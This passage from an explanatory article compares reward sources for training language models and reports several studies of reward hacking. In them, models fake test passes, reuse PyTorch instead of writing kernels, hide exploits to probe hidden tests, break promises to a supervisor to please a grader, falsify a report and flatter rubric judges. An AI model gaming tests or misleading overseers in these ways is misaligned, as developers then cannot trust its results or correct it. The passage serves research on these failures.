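|---|---|---|
| Source of judgement | preference labels | answer keys, tests and format checks |
| Raters' label bias | remains | absent |
| Fitting error in the reward | remains, in the implicit reward | absent |
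| Fresh responses during training | no | yes |
| Suitable tasks | any where raters can compare answers | those with a checkable answer |

A rule scores unfamiliar answers as reliably as familiar ones, so the policy can explore without its reward becoming less reliable. This helps explain why, in Xu and colleagues' experiment, PPO with test-based rewards improved Code Llama, while DPO on fixed preference pairs made it much worse.

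A pass-or-fail reward leaves less room for bias because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Passing answers therefore keep their relative probabilities, and a padded correct answer gains no more than a concise one.

But the factor is also the same for an answer that passes without doing what the developers meant. Suppose the reference model solves a programming problem properly in 2% of attempts, and in another 1% writes a program that only returns the tests' expected outputs. Under strong optimisation, nearly every program passes, and a third of them are fakes. On a harder problem, where proper solutions make up only 0.1% of attempts and fakes still make up 1%, 91% of the final programs are fakes. Multiple-choice questions have a milder version of this problem, because a guess among four options gets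 the full reward a quarter of the time.

### Passing the test without doing the task

*Kevin* (2025) describes such a failure in a model trained to replace existing code from the PyTorch library with fast programs for graphics processors. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the PyTorch code instead, which gave correct results without writing a replacement. The developers explain that when a model can't write a correct program, cheats may be the only answers that earn a reward, and GRPO then reinforces them disproportionately. If a cheat were the only rewarded answer in a group of 16, it would get the advantage of 3.87 calculated above.

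A stronger 32-billion-parameter model cheated less crudely, rewriting the simple operations but leaving the computationally heavy ones, which were worth optimising, to PyTorch. The developers responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. Such loopholes are easier to close in rules than in a learned reward model, but someone has to notice them first.

A model that learns to cheat on one task can also cheat on new ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models with verifiable rewards in an environment where they could cheat, then tested them on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. Models that had learned to cheat did so on both, though less often on the harder LeetCode problems.

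Clear instructions seem to reduce cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that coding agents gamed tests far more often when the problem was ambiguous, although it compared only nine ambiguous problems with 145 clear ones. It found no significant trend over time. In 2026, using one standard test set-up, the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested. Among other things, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

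### Training that favours the grader

Those cheats exploit flaws in particular tests. Reinforcement learning might also teach a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. During training, this can look exactly like good behaviour because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

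Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Model taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Model taught that the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader changed the result by 16 percentage points early in training and by 78 points late. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy apparently behaved well because it expected a reward for doing so. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

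Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

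On one style choice, an ordinary gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the average shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating one.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the study did not compare rule-based graders with learned ones. The false documents may also have influenced the models in unintended ways. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method usually identified that party correctly. It failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users, which the researchers attribute to that model's weak training. If the finding holds, a more accurate rule would not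 fully solve the problem, because a policy can learn to follow the grader even when the grader makes no mistakes.

### What open models use

The reports that laboratories published in 2025 and 2026 show no single replacement for the reward model:

- **DPO followed by rules.** The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 this way, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. It kept both stages for Olmo 3 and extended the rule-checked rewards beyond mathematics, to code, precise instructions and general subjects. These checks don't test directly for the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found after Olmo 3's DPO stage.
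- **DPO with a learned reward model.** For the instruction-following versions of *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral used online DPO, with a learned reward model to rank each new pair of responses. Mistral found this significantly better than offline DPO, particularly for preventing answers that never end.
- **An explicit reward model and rules.** NVIDIA trained a generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which is a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before scoring them. NVIDIA cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder to exploit. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same design after a stage of verifiable rewards, with an adjustment for length and a bonus for good answers that are concise, so its developers evidently still expect some length bias.
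- **Rules only.** JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 with verifiable rewards after supervised fine-tuning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt had a programmatic check, so the developers could avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate training.

DeepSeek has since added another step. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained more than ten specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trained one model to match their next-token probabilities on its own responses. This merging step needs no reward, but because the merged model imitates the specialists, it could inherit any bias they learned from their rewards.

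### Rubrics and language-model judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might award points for naming the right treatment, warning about a drug interaction and advising when to see a doctor. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make training depend heavily on the judge's quality.

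The judge is a learned scorer, even if nobody trained it on preference pairs for this purpose. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models its score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias may favour long answers, flattery or answers that vouch for their own correctness. GRPO can make even a tiny bias matter. Suppose four answers are equally good, but the judge gives one of them 0.01 points more because it praises itself. After division by the standard deviation, that answer has an advantage of 1.73, the same as a correct answer in the earlier group with four correct out of 16. Random noise in the scores would dilute this effect, but the bias pushes in the same direction every time.

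Policies learn to exploit these weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and graded them with both the training judge and a stronger one. The policy learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely as much on exploiting any one of them. This improved the stronger judge's scores on new tasks. However, a judge that favours long answers on every criterion would still favour them on the ones that remain.

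Training the judge can also produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge with 4 billion parameters supplied the reward for a policy of the same size. When the trained judge reasoned before its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 on the Elo scale used in chess, then fell to 501. On the standard scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with its later self. At the same point in training, a policy with an untrained judge had a rating of 542. When the trained judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the policy did better, with a peak of 961.

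Judges can nevertheless correct some of the failings of rules. A judge can assess how a software agent produced a program, which a test suite can't do because it checks only the finished program. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a rubric-based judge to select training examples for software agents. This encouraged good working habits, discouraged bad ones and improved results on the test set.

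### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published complete training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much those models rely on DPO, explicit reward models, rules or judges. Even OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update left out how much weight each reward signal had. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper on R1, told Scientific American in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that without such disclosure it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.
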